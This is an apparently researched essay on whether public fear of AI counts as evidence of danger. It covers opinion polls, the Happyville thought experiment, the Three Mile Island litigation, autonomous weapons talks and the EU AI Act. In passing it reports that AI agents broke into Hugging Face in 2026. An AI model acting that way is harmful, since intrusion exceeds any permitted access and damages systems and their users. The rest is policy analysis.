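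Theusch was commenting on an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, October). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). Such answers express a policy preference, which people can hold without being afraid. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 American adults in February and March. Of the 84 who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country, 43% still thought the government had done too little to regulate it (the center's first report).

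Opposition to data centres is an even worse measure of fear. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% in the spring to 61% in June and July. Over the same period, the share expecting AI to be bad for the country went from 42% to 39%, which could be chance. The later survey questioned 1,320 adults, nearly all of whom had taken part in the spring. When the Quinnipiac University Poll gave opponents a list of possible reasons in March, 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise, all of which would also be reasons to oppose an aluminium smelter.

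### Which uses worry people

The public expects AI's effects to differ between areas of life, whereas people who simply disliked AI would expect it to do harm everywhere. Annenberg asked about AI's likely effect over the next ten years on 13 areas of life, seven of them in spring and six in summer. For medical research, 57% expected a positive effect and 16% a negative one. In the other 12 areas, pessimists outnumbered optimists by margins ranging from seven points for government services to 63 points for personal privacy.

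Fear has to vary between uses of AI, as it does in the polls, to be evidence of danger. If people feared every use equally, their fear would be as likely for a safe use as for a dangerous one (a likelihood ratio of 1). But people can distinguish between uses and still fear the wrong ones. Nobody can yet check a ten-year forecast, so the variation shows only that the public's fear could be informative.

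The October poll has the same limitation. In it, 73% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs and 54% that it would increase inequality. AI agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, so the public was most worried about the one harm in the poll that AI had recently caused very publicly. That could be a sensible response to evidence or the availability heuristic. But security worries weren't new. In Annenberg's summer interviews, which ended on 19 July, just before OpenAI said that its agents were responsible, 69% already expected AI to harm privacy and data security.

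A common explanation for the fear is ignorance. *Are the robots taking over?* (Hilliard et al., 2024) argues that a lack of education about AI is one of the greatest drivers of fear that it will end humanity, along with films and exaggerated news. (Hilliard and one of her two co-authors worked for Holistic AI, a company that helps clients manage AI risks.) In the Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 adults in March, however, 50% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The first group was also more likely to be very excited about it, by 12% to 3%. People may overrate their own knowledge, as the paper points out, so this isn't strong evidence that learning about AI makes people afraid, but it is a reason to doubt that education would calm them.

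Using AI is different from knowing about it, and heavy users are calmer about AI in general. Annenberg's figures show where they are calmer:

| Share expecting a negative effect on | People who hadn't used AI in the past month | People who had used it many times or almost daily |
|---|---|---|
| The country overall | 54% | 29% |
| Medical research (spring survey) | 27% | 10% |
| Education | 49% | 31% |
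| Children's safety online | 66% | 55% |
| Jobs | 58% | 57% |
| Privacy and data security | 68% | 69% |

People who like AI use it more, so these figures can't show that using it changes anyone's mind. But they show that fears about jobs and privacy are as common among AI's keenest users as among people who avoid it, which is hard to explain by unfamiliarity. Heavy use doesn't confirm those fears either, because someone who gets good answers from a chatbot every day learns that it is useful for studying, but not what the company does with her questions or whether her employer will replace her with AI.

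Age also complicates the idea that familiarity reduces fear. Adults under 30 use AI more than people over 65, but 47% of them expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 30% of the older group. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) links young people's growing concern to jobs. According to Gallup (2026), the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year. Young adults are the most likely to be looking for a first job, so they may have noticed something that retired people haven't. They may also have read the same alarming articles.

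### Fear that follows warnings

Suppose an official has already taken the AI researchers' warnings into account. If the public is afraid because it heard those warnings, its fear gives her no further evidence that they are right.

Some fear clearly follows warnings. In 2023, after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, the polling company YouGov asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share choosing robots or AI had risen by ten points since early 2022; in 2016 it had been 5% (YouGov 2023). In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, in which reading headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more concerned about it. After the warnings of September 2026, almost one in four Britons told the pollster Opinium that they were using AI less or had stopped because of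 them (LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*). People aren't always right about why they changed their behaviour, but YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also reported growing worry that month.

General opinion of AI moved much less. In March, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. By the end of September, after the break-in at Hugging Face, Jacob Coxon's resignation and weeks of headlines, the figure was 53%. Reuters/Ipsos found that the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, but each poll has a margin of error of about three points, so opinion may not have changed. The larger rise came earlier, from 44% in Quinnipiac's April 2025 poll to 55% in March. In May 2026, 71% of Americans already thought AI was developing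 too fast, according to YouGov (2026), which is more than AP-NORC found in October, although the two pollsters used different methods.

So most of the public's unease can't have come from the September warnings. It could still have come from older warnings or from films such as *The Terminator*, which Theusch mentioned. Most people have no evidence of their own about extinction, and their fear of it is probably borrowed from experts, journalists and screenwriters, though polls can't measure how much comes from each. They do have evidence about other harms. In March, 28% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had shared a video and later found out that AI had made it. If people fear being deceived by AI because it has already happened to them, their fear is independent of anything Coxon said.

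Warnings of extinction don't seem to drive out these everyday worries. During Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, when the newspapers were full of threats to humanity, only 18% of Britons said AI made them think first of survival. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* found that 50% thought first of matters such as jobs and society, and that neither figure had changed much since an earlier survey. Hoes and Gilardi also found that headlines about catastrophe did not make people less concerned about AI's immediate harms.

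Political party also affects who is worried. In late September 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). AI isn't more dangerous to Democrats, so at least one party's supporters are responding to something besides the size of the danger. President Trump had called the warnings a "hoax", and many Republicans presumably believed him. Kahan would expect the gap between the parties to grow as people learn more.

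Pollsters could easily find out more about whether people's fear of AI comes from warnings in the news. Reuters/Ipsos asked whether people had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown, and 69% said they had. If the other 31% were just as worried, that news could hardly be the reason. But people who follow the news differ from those who don't in other ways, so a better test would be to question the same people before and after the next warning.

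### What makes a use of AI unacceptable

Polls about concern don't show what people object to. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, tried to find out by asking Americans about 100 specific uses of AI and ways of treating it. They recruited 600 people, chosen to match the population in sex, age and political affiliation, and kept 589 after excluding those who failed attention checks, answered too quickly or looked like bots. Each participant saw 12 of the 100 items and ticked whether each one was risky, benefited someone, was dishonest, was unnatural or reduced accountability. They then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7.

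Letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons had the lowest average acceptability, at 1.31, and thanking an AI assistant had the highest, at 6.01. To see whether the five qualities could predict these averages, the researchers fitted a formula to 99 of the items and used it to predict the hundredth, then repeated this for each item. The predictions accounted for 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability, compared with 69.6% when the formula included only risk and benefit.

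Dishonesty, unnaturalness and lost accountability therefore predict a good deal that risk and benefit don't. Their importance also depends on who is using the AI. When an organisation uses it, an item that everyone thinks reduces accountability scores about one point lower than an otherwise similar item that nobody thinks reduces it. When people use AI in their private lives, the difference is only about a tenth of a point. This makes sense because a person who lets an AI plan her holiday doesn't have to answer to anyone for the result.

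The 91.4% probably overstates how well the qualities explain people's judgements. Participants ticked the qualities just before they rated acceptability, so someone who already disliked an idea may have ticked "dishonest" to express it. To check this, the researchers averaged the ticks of people who accepted an item with those of people who rejected it, giving the two groups equal weight. The qualities then predicted 46.6% of the variation, which is still a lot. The study also predicts averages, which hide much of the disagreement between individuals.

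Eriksson and colleagues didn't measure emotions, so they can't say whether anyone perceived dishonesty by feeling indignant at it, as Roeser would expect. A good prediction also doesn't show that the judgements are right. A study in the 1970s might have found that judging test-tube babies "unnatural" predicted opposition to them just as well. Dishonesty and lost accountability are better reasons to object than unnaturalness, because people can explain who is wronged.

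### After information and discussion

If a fear rests on mistakes, it should shrink when people get accurate information and time to discuss it. Deliberative polls test this by surveying a random sample of the public, giving them balanced briefing material, letting them talk in small groups and question experts, and then repeating the survey.

The clearest before-and-after results concern nuclear power. In 2017 South Korea's government asked 471 citizens whether to finish two half-built reactors. In the first survey 37% were in favour, 28% were against and the rest were undecided. After a month of study and a three-day meeting, 59.5% were in favour and 40.5% against, and the government resumed construction. But 53% of the citizens also recommended that the country reduce its use of nuclear power. In Japan, by contrast, support for giving up nuclear power entirely rose from 33% to 47% in a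 deliberative poll of 285 people in August 2012, 17 months after Fukushima.

Neither exercise measured fear, but together they show that information does not always make people more favourable to a feared technology. The Korean citizens could accept two particular reactors and still want fewer reactors in future, which an ordinary poll about "concern" would have missed.

Forums on AI have mostly focused on what rules people want, so they provide less evidence about whether fear lasts. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss chatbots. By the end, majorities in each country accepted that a chatbot could seem human or use earlier conversations to improve its answers, provided that users were told. In 2019 two British citizens' juries, with 36 members in all, spent five days considering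 when an AI system should have to explain its decisions. They preferred accuracy to explanations for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but not for recruitment or criminal justice. Like Annenberg's respondents, they distinguished medicine from other uses, and they did so after hearing from experts.

A deliberative poll on fear of AI would need to ask people, before and after the discussion, how afraid they are, how likely they think particular harms are and which risks they would accept. If people's estimates of the danger fell but they still rejected the same uses of AI, their objections probably never depended on those estimates.

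### Emotional deliberation

Organisers of such forums usually treat emotions as something for participants to get past. Sabine Roeser and Udo Pesch proposed a different approach in *An Emotional Deliberation Approach to Risk* (2016). They think officials tend to make one of two mistakes. Some ignore the public's emotions as irrational. Others accept them as a fixed fact about public opinion and cancel a project because people are afraid. In both cases nobody finds out what the emotion is about. Roeser and Pesch want the public, experts and officials all to discuss their emotions and the values behind them.

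Suppose a transport department in Minnesota used this method to discuss self-driving trucks and invited Theusch. He says he is afraid, and the moderator asks him why. If he fears crashes, an engineer can show him crash records. If he fears losing his income at 58, the records are irrelevant, but a promise of retraining or early retirement might help. If he is thinking of *The Terminator*, he may decide after some discussion that the film is a poor reason to oppose the trucks. The engineer then has to explain her own enthusiasm, which might come from a financial stake in the trucks or from knowing someone who was killed by a tired driver. Finally, everyone says whether their feelings have changed and what terms they would accept.

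A poll would have recorded Theusch as "very concerned" and the engineer as "very excited". The discussion separates claims that somebody can check from demands about fairness, which seems a clear advantage. But Roeser and Pesch's case for emotional deliberation is mainly philosophical. No published trial seems to have compared it with an ordinary discussion of the same technology. A researcher could run one by randomly assigning groups to moderators who do or don't ask about feelings, then comparing what participants know and how many affected people they have thought about.

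Critics of deliberation worry that it favours confident, educated speakers. The political scientist Lynn Sanders argued in 1997 that people listen more to those who already have status, and that such people find it easier to argue in calm, general terms. Asking about emotions might help, since Theusch can describe his fear without knowing any economics. But some people describe feelings much better than others, and a moving story may win more support than a good one told badly. In experiments with five-person groups, Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker found that women who were outnumbered spoke much less than their share when the group decided by majority vote, but not when the decision had to be unanimous. In the King's College London survey, 18% of women agreed that AI was positive for humanity and 44% disagreed, while men were more evenly divided. A forum whose design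 leads women to speak less could therefore understate the public's objections to AI.

Discussion can also make prejudice worse. In a 1970 study by David Myers and George Bishop, groups of relatively prejudiced American high-school students became more prejudiced after discussing race together, while the least prejudiced groups became less so. People who are afraid of AI might similarly frighten one another if they discussed it together, and a group of software developers might become more enthusiastic. Rules seem to reduce the danger. In a Finnish experiment on immigration that Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä published in 2015, people with anti-immigrant views read balanced information and talked with a trained moderator, and they became more tolerant even in groups of like-minded people. This result is encouraging, although the moderators didn't ask people to dwell on their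 anger.

### Danger, values and distrust

An official who has read the researchers' warnings and the report on the Hugging Face break-in should hardly change her estimate of extinction risk after learning that 73% of the public is concerned about it. Having worked in technology doesn't seem to affect this fear much. YouGov found that 43% of Americans who had ever worked in the industry were concerned that some technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all Americans. The official should take more notice of fears about harms that people encounter themselves. When YouGov interviewed people in the UK about AI, 32% brought up misuse such as fraud, deepfakes and abuse. If many of them had been victims, their answers would be a good reason to look for harms missing from official statistics.

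The polls are better evidence of what people value, but even here a single answer can have several explanations. Quinnipiac asked Americans in March to imagine that an AI tool was proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, and 81% wanted both the AI and a human. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, took this as a sign of distrust. But people may also want a doctor who is answerable for the diagnosis, which is a value. Or they may have assumed that two readers catch more tumours than one, which the question didn't rule out. Another result is easier to interpret. Eighty per cent were unwilling to have an AI program as their direct supervisor, and the question didn't mention any danger.

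Much of the fear of AI recorded in polls is distrust of the people in charge of it. In September, 52% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm than about AI agents acting on their own, while 33% said the opposite. Seventy-four per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In Britain, 59% of people had an unfavourable opinion of AI companies, compared with 52% for arms manufacturers, according to TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*. About four in ten Americans in the AP-NORC poll also trusted neither party to handle AI.

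Distrust can be fitting or not, and this is easier to check than whether a fear of extinction is fitting, because people can compare what companies promised with what they did. Distrust also affects how much danger a reasonable person should expect. Someone who can't inspect an AI model has to rely on whoever can, and if she has good reason to think that they would hide a fault, their reassurance is very weak evidence of safety. The company's word that a new model was safer wouldn't reduce her fear, but an independent inspection might. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans said they would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

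## How courts, treaties and AI rules treat fear

Officials sometimes have to respond to a public fear they think is mistaken. They might treat the fear as evidence of danger, though it adds nothing if they already have all the information it is based on. They might count the fear itself as a harm, because frightened people suffer even when they are safe. Or they might decide that a democracy should give people what they want, even if they want it because of an unfounded fear.

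### Clean water in Happyville

In *Trouble in Happyville* (1992), the economist Paul Portney imagined a town to test how officials should weigh fears that scientific evidence doesn't support. Happyville has 1,000 adults, an above-average cancer rate and a natural contaminant in its drinking water. Every resident believes the contaminant may be causing the cancers, and each is willing to pay $1,000 a year to have it removed. Ten of the world's best risk assessors, including several who work for an activist group, find no sign that it causes cancer, even at much higher doses. The town's director of environmental protection has explained this repeatedly and well, but the residents are still frightened because they distrust all government officials.

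Portney asked his readers how large the annual benefits of removing the contaminant would be. They could be $1 million, nothing or something in between.

The fear is very weak evidence. It is based on the town's above-average cancer rate, but roughly half of all towns have one, and in a town this small a few extra cases could be chance. The assessors' tests address the question directly.

One argument for complying is that economists usually measure benefits by what people are willing to pay. Nobody checks whether people who buy expensive vitamins have good reasons for wanting them. The residents would be spending their own money, and since all of them are willing, nobody would be forced to pay because of a neighbour's fear, though people in real towns rarely all agree. The residents are also suffering, and clean water might let them stop worrying.

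On the other side, the residents mostly want to avoid cancer, and the treatment wouldn't prevent any. A director who installs it offers them protection that he knows they won't get. The same $1 million a year could pay for cancer screening that might save some of them. If false fears counted in full, an official could also make any safety project look worthwhile by frightening people first. The residents might not even feel better, since people who don't believe officials about the water may not believe them about the filter.

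Suppose, for illustration, that $850 of each resident's $1,000 is for avoiding cancer and $150 is for peace of mind. A director who rejects the false belief but counts the fear as a harm would put the benefits at $150,000. He would install a system that cost $100,000 a year but refuse one that cost $600,000. A director who respected what the residents wanted would install either.

Portney then changed the story so that a company had put the harmless contaminant in the water and the town was suing it. He asked whether readers who had answered $1 million would also make the company pay $1 million a year in damages. Hesitating is reasonable, because respect for people's wishes about their own money doesn't give them a claim to anyone else's. The residents could still be indignant that a company had put something in their water without asking. That indignation would be fitting even though their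 fear is not, and it might justify a fine, but the $1 million measures their fear rather than how badly the company behaved.

### A director who knows better

*Regulation in Happyville* (Salanié and Treich, 2009) presents an economic model of the puzzle with two kinds of well-meaning director. A "populist" director tries to make citizens as well off as possible according to their own mistaken beliefs, so he may pay to clean the water. The main result is that a "paternalistic" director may clean it too, even though he relies on his own correct beliefs, because he has to take into account how citizens respond to their fear.

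Suppose that 1,000 frightened residents each spend $400 a year on bottled water, and that treating the tap water would cost $300 a year per resident. If the treatment led them to drink tap water again, it would save the town $100,000 a year, even though it removed nothing harmful. A paternalistic director would install it for that saving alone, but would refuse if he expected residents to keep buying bottled water.

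A related working paper, Salanié and Treich's *Regulating an agent with different beliefs*, concludes that in many situations, how much a regulator should change a policy depends on how far people's beliefs are from the truth, not on whether they overestimate or underestimate the risk. Happyville's residents waste money on avoiding safe water. People in another town who wrongly thought their polluted water was safe would take no precautions and fall ill. Either mistake can give a regulator reason to clean the water more thoroughly than if people knew the facts.

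The director can count the cost of the bottled water without treating the residents' fear as evidence or deferring to it. Fear of safer technology can also cause harm, as when someone afraid of a driverless taxi drives home tired instead. But these effects don't always justify giving people what they ask for. If a trusted outsider could persuade the residents for $20,000, that would be much better value than a filter. Portney stipulates that nothing persuades them, but real officials should be slow to assume this.

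### Three Mile Island in the Supreme Court

A dispute over residents' fear reached the US Supreme Court after the accident at Three Mile Island. One of the plant's two reactors melted down in March 1979. The other had been off for refuelling, and its owner wanted to restart it. A residents' group called People Against Nuclear Energy (PANE) said that a restart would cause severe psychological harm. Its members described anxiety, helplessness, skin rashes and worsening ulcers, and they feared that businesses and doctors would avoid the area.

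The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of major decisions before making them. PANE argued that this requirement covered the harm its members' fear would cause. An appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. PANE* (1983).

In *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), which Environmental Law Reporter prints in full, the Court accepted that human health includes psychological health and did not deny that the residents might suffer as they said. But it reasoned that the Act protects the physical environment, so an effect counts only if a change in that environment causes it fairly directly. Here a restart would create a risk of an accident, residents would perceive the risk, and the perception would make them ill. The Court found this chain too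 long because a risk has not yet happened in the physical world. Justice Brennan added in a separate opinion that psychological harm from something people directly saw, heard or smelled would have been different.

The Court also worried that, in practice, regulators would have to hire psychiatrists and neighbours of a new jail could demand the same consideration. It doubted that an agency could tell people made ill by a risk from people made ill by anger at a policy. It said that disagreements about policy belong in the political process.

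The decision deals with all three ways of counting fear. The regulator had already assessed the chance and effects of an accident, so the Court did not need the residents' fear as evidence. It held that this law did not cover fear as a harm, and it left the residents' preference for politicians to consider. The Court did not call the fear irrational. It noted only, in a footnote, that PANE's members thought another accident much more likely than the regulator did.

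Opponents of the restart had little success through politics. In a non-binding vote in May 1982, people in three nearby counties opposed it by about two to one. But the decision belonged to an unelected commission, and the reactor started again in October 1985. It ran until 2019 without a serious accident. That record suggests that the regulator was right about the danger, but it doesn't rule out that worry made people ill in the meantime.

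Other American courts have found ways to do what the Supreme Court had thought difficult, and in 2003 the Court did so itself. It held that railway workers with asbestosis, a lung disease, could win damages for their fear of cancer if they proved that the fear was genuine and serious. The workers were already physically ill from their employer's asbestos, which made false claims less likely.

New York's highest court went further in 1993, in a case about land next to a high-voltage power line. Buyers feared that such lines cause cancer, which lowered the land's value. The court held that the owners could claim for the loss without showing that the fear was reasonable, because they lose just as much money if the buyers are wrong. The court's reasoning is close to Salanié and Treich's, since it treats other people's fear as a fact with measurable costs, though the fear would be a bad reason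 to ban power lines.

### The public conscience and autonomous weapons

One old rule of war refers directly to public feeling, which environmental review left to politics. The Russian jurist Fyodor Martens proposed it in 1899 for cases that no treaty covers. Its 1907 wording keeps people under the protection of custom, the laws of humanity and "the dictates of the public conscience". A similar clause appears in the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions.

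Campaigners argue that weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision would violate this clause. Lawyers disagree about whether it can make a weapon illegal without a treaty. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice affirmed that the clause still applied but did not find that using such weapons would be illegal in every case. Appeals to public conscience have more obviously succeeded in persuading states to write new treaties, and the preamble to the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines mentions public conscience.

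Campaigners usually cite polls as evidence of what the public conscience requires. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) describes an Ipsos poll of nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries. Of those with a firm opinion, 75% opposed killer robots. That is about 62% of everyone polled, because 17% weren't sure. In ten of the countries, though, the people sampled were richer and more likely to be online than the general population.

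A poll of this kind doesn't show what people are opposing. The political scientist Michael Horowitz told some Americans to suppose that autonomous weapons would protect US troops and work better than the alternatives. Opposition fell, and he concluded that it is "contextual, as with nuclear weapons". Charli Carpenter, whose earlier survey had found a majority of Americans opposed, criticised him in Duck of Minerva's *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016) for priming people with those assumptions before asking. Horowitz replied in Duck of Minerva's *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that they agreed on a good deal. Her survey had shown widespread opposition in principle, and his showed that attitudes vary with how politicians or campaigners present the weapons.

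*Algorithmic Aversion*, an article in the journal *Security Studies*, reports a later experiment, a June 2022 survey of 999 American adults. They read about a United Nations force that wanted to attack a suspected insurgent camp in a Nigerian village, and chose between a drone with a human pilot and one whose program picks the target. Their choices depended heavily on accuracy.

Only 7% of participants who got no further information preferred the autonomous drone. The odds of choosing it roughly doubled among participants who read that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents. When the piloted drone was slightly more likely to make that mistake, the odds rose another tenfold. Together these figures imply that about 60% then preferred the autonomous drone. A much higher error rate for the piloted drone had little further effect.

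Many people's opposition therefore depends on a belief about errors, which evidence could change. A separate sample of 300 people guessed, on average, that the autonomous drone had a 55% risk of hitting the wrong target and the piloted one 37%. If engineers build an autonomous weapon that is clearly more accurate than a human pilot, public opposition may not last. But many participants still rejected the more accurate drone. Some may not have believed what they read, and others presumably objected to something besides mistakes.

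In another sample, 57% thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable if an autonomous drone killed civilians. But telling participants that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths did not make them more willing to use the drone.

The experiment also can't show that people would allow these weapons, because participants had to choose one of the two drones. They could have opposed both, just as someone who opposes the death penalty can still say which method of execution is less cruel.

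In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) avoided that problem by asking 9,000 people in nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. A system that destroys enemy units without human intervention had the least support in every country, including China and the United States. People who thought it morally wrong for machines to decide about life and death were less likely to accept that use, but this belief made much less difference to their views of the other five. Surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of military AI overall. The researchers suggest that some of them see military AI as strategically necessary, in which case fear of AI can lead people to want their own army to use more of it.

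### Is repugnance wise?

*Algorithmic Aversion* notes that about 66% of those who opposed autonomous weapons in the Ipsos poll said that letting machines decide to kill would "cross a moral line". Many of them might find it hard to say why, but the American bioethicist Leon Kass thought that people in this position may still know something. In his 1997 essay *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, he argued against human cloning partly because it repels people. He claimed that in crucial cases, repugnance expresses a wisdom that nobody can fully put into arguments. His example was incest between a father and his adult daughter, which nearly everyone rejects even if both consent, and even without being able to give a convincing reason.

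Kass conceded that revulsion isn't an argument and that people now accept some things that once repelled them. He had objected to in vitro fertilisation in the early 1970s. He therefore needs a way to distinguish wise repugnance from unwise repugnance, and he doesn't offer a reliable one.

Martha Nussbaum replied in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004) that disgust is an especially bad guide to law. She relied on experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin, in which people refused juice that a sterilised cockroach had touched, even though they knew it was safe. According to Nussbaum, disgust is a reaction to things that seem contaminated or remind us that we are animals who will die. People have repeatedly directed it at groups who had harmed nobody, such as Jews, women, gay men and members of lower castes. If an act harms someone, as incest often does, the harm is a reason for a law and the disgust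 is unnecessary.

Nussbaum thinks indignation is a much better basis for law than disgust because indignation is about a wrong or a harm, and an indignant person can give reasons that others can examine. Fear can also be reasonable, as the law recognises when someone kills in self-defence.

The disagreement matters for autonomous weapons because opponents could be feeling either disgust or indignation. If an opponent says only that she shudders at the idea of a machine choosing whom to kill, Kass would take the shudder seriously, but Nussbaum would ask who is wronged. The opponent might answer that a machine has no conception of what killing means, so its victim cannot appeal to its mercy. Critics reply that it may make no difference to a dead man whether a person or a program chose him. They may be right, but people can debate that point in a way they can't debate a shudder.

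Nussbaum's requirement is the better one for a law, since a law has to bind people who don't share the feeling. Kass is more persuasive about the stage before a law is made. If a proposal repels many people who can't say why, a government has some reason to wait while they try to work it out.

The philosopher Peter Asaro similarly argued in 2016 that the public conscience in the Martens clause involves reflection and discussion, so it can't simply be whatever most people tell a pollster. The deliberative forums and emotional deliberation described earlier would come closer to capturing it than a poll does.

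### Two more years of talks in Geneva

Even if the public conscience on autonomous weapons were clear, governments would still have to turn it into a treaty. States have discussed these weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or hit civilians indiscriminately. At a five-day review conference that ended on 21 November 2026, they agreed to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding.

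That is much less than most states wanted. The month before, 163 of them had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution to negotiate an instrument, and Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding one by the end of 2026. But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block an agreement. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for the weak wording, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Max Tegmark, a physicist and campaigner on AI risk, complained that states had agreed only to talk "for the 14th year".

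The consensus rule lets one government block a treaty despite public opposition to the weapons in 127 countries. The public conscience may give diplomats in Geneva a reason to start talks, but the governments that most want the weapons decide whether those talks produce a law. Defenders of the rule can say that a treaty would achieve little without the states that build the weapons.

### Risks "judged to be acceptable" in the European Union

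The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers acceptable risk in more detail than either the Martens clause or the American environmental statute. Legislators themselves decided that the risk from a few uses is unacceptable. For example, they banned scoring people by their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment, and a company cannot avoid the ban by arguing that its own version is safe enough.

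For "high-risk" systems, such as those that help to select job applicants or decide on public benefits, Article 9 requires each system to have safeguards such that the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system overall, "is judged to be acceptable". Article 9 doesn't specify who makes this judgement, but the Act makes the system's provider, usually the company that developed it, responsible for meeting the requirement. For most of the listed uses, the provider also checks its own compliance before launch, though national authorities can investigate later. The Act doesn't set a level of risk that counts as acceptable.

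These duties were due to start in August 2026. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 delayed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

The people a system affects have a small part in the judgement. The Act's preamble says that providers should involve outside experts and stakeholders "when relevant". Public bodies and some companies that use high-risk systems must assess in advance how these systems might affect people's fundamental rights. They must identify the groups likely to suffer and the harms those groups might face, but the preamble says only that they "could" involve the groups' representatives.

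Under these rules, the Dutch tax authority's risk model would probably have counted as high-risk. Officials would have had to write down that it might harm parents with foreign nationality, which could have made someone stop, but they would not have had to consult any of those parents. A parent could later have complained to a supervisory authority and, if the score had contributed to a decision against her, asked for an explanation. Those rights would have helped her only after the harm, and only if she had known about the model.

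The rules for medical devices show that a law or standard can require more. ISO 14971, the international standard on managing their risks, also lets the manufacturer decide which risks are acceptable, but it requires the manufacturer's policy to take account of "known stakeholder concerns". If a maker of insulin pumps knows that patients dread a silent failure, it has to consider that dread when it sets its criteria, even if such failures are rare. The standard doesn't specify how much weight to give the concern, so the manufacturer can still decide that the risk is acceptable.

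Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino argued in 2023, when the AI Act was still a draft, that judgements of acceptable risk depend on values and need input from the people affected to be legitimate. A job applicant who can't assess the software can still say whether she would accept a one in 50 chance of being wrongly rejected in exchange for a faster reply.

### The most powerful models

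General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, come under different articles. Developers of the most powerful ones have had to assess and reduce "systemic" risks since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce this in August 2026. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains one way to comply. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

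Under the code, a developer has to set criteria in advance for when each risk is acceptable, normally as measurable levels of capability. It then tests the model, adds a safety margin for what the tests may have missed, and explicitly decides whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. If they aren't, it must reduce them before going ahead. The developer sends its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office, which can ask questions and demand changes but doesn't license models beforehand.

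Public concern can enter the code at one point, when developers gather information about a risk. They may use surveys and community consultations, for instance to learn how models affect vulnerable people. What people report is then treated as evidence of harm. The code doesn't require developers to find out which risks people would accept, and they can choose other methods instead.

That would matter less if a developer had the same reasons for caution as everyone else. Suppose that releasing a model would bring its developer $2 billion in profit and its users another $1 billion in benefits, with a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost other people $500 billion. The expected cost is $5 billion, which exceeds the $3 billion in total benefits. But a developer worth $100 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion, and it would gain on average by releasing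 the model. The developer could make this choice even if it had estimated the probability perfectly and sincerely believed the risk was acceptable.

OpenAI, which signed the code, also has its own rule, the Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version covers biological and chemical dangers, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. If a model reaches the "High" capability level in one of these areas, OpenAI may release it only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A group of staff reviews the evidence and recommends a decision. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, then decides and accepts any remaining risk, although the board can reverse the decision.

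| | Who decides that a risk is acceptable | By what standard | How affected people can contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider | The remaining risk must be acceptable, but the Act sets no level | Providers should consult outsiders when relevant |
| EU code, most powerful models | The developer | Criteria that it sets in advance, with a safety margin | Developers may use surveys to gather evidence of harm |
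| OpenAI's framework of 2025 | The chief executive or someone he appoints | Safeguards must sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | It gives them no formal part |

OpenAI's rule is clearer than the AI Act about who is accountable, because it makes one person accept the risk. Its definition of severe harm also helps keep a vivid but minor danger from dominating the decision. But the definition leaves out much of what people fear. An injustice like the Dutch benefits scandal would fall far below the threshold, and so would the harm from a chatbot that hurt a few hundred teenagers. OpenAI has other policies for such harms, but they are not part of this decision.

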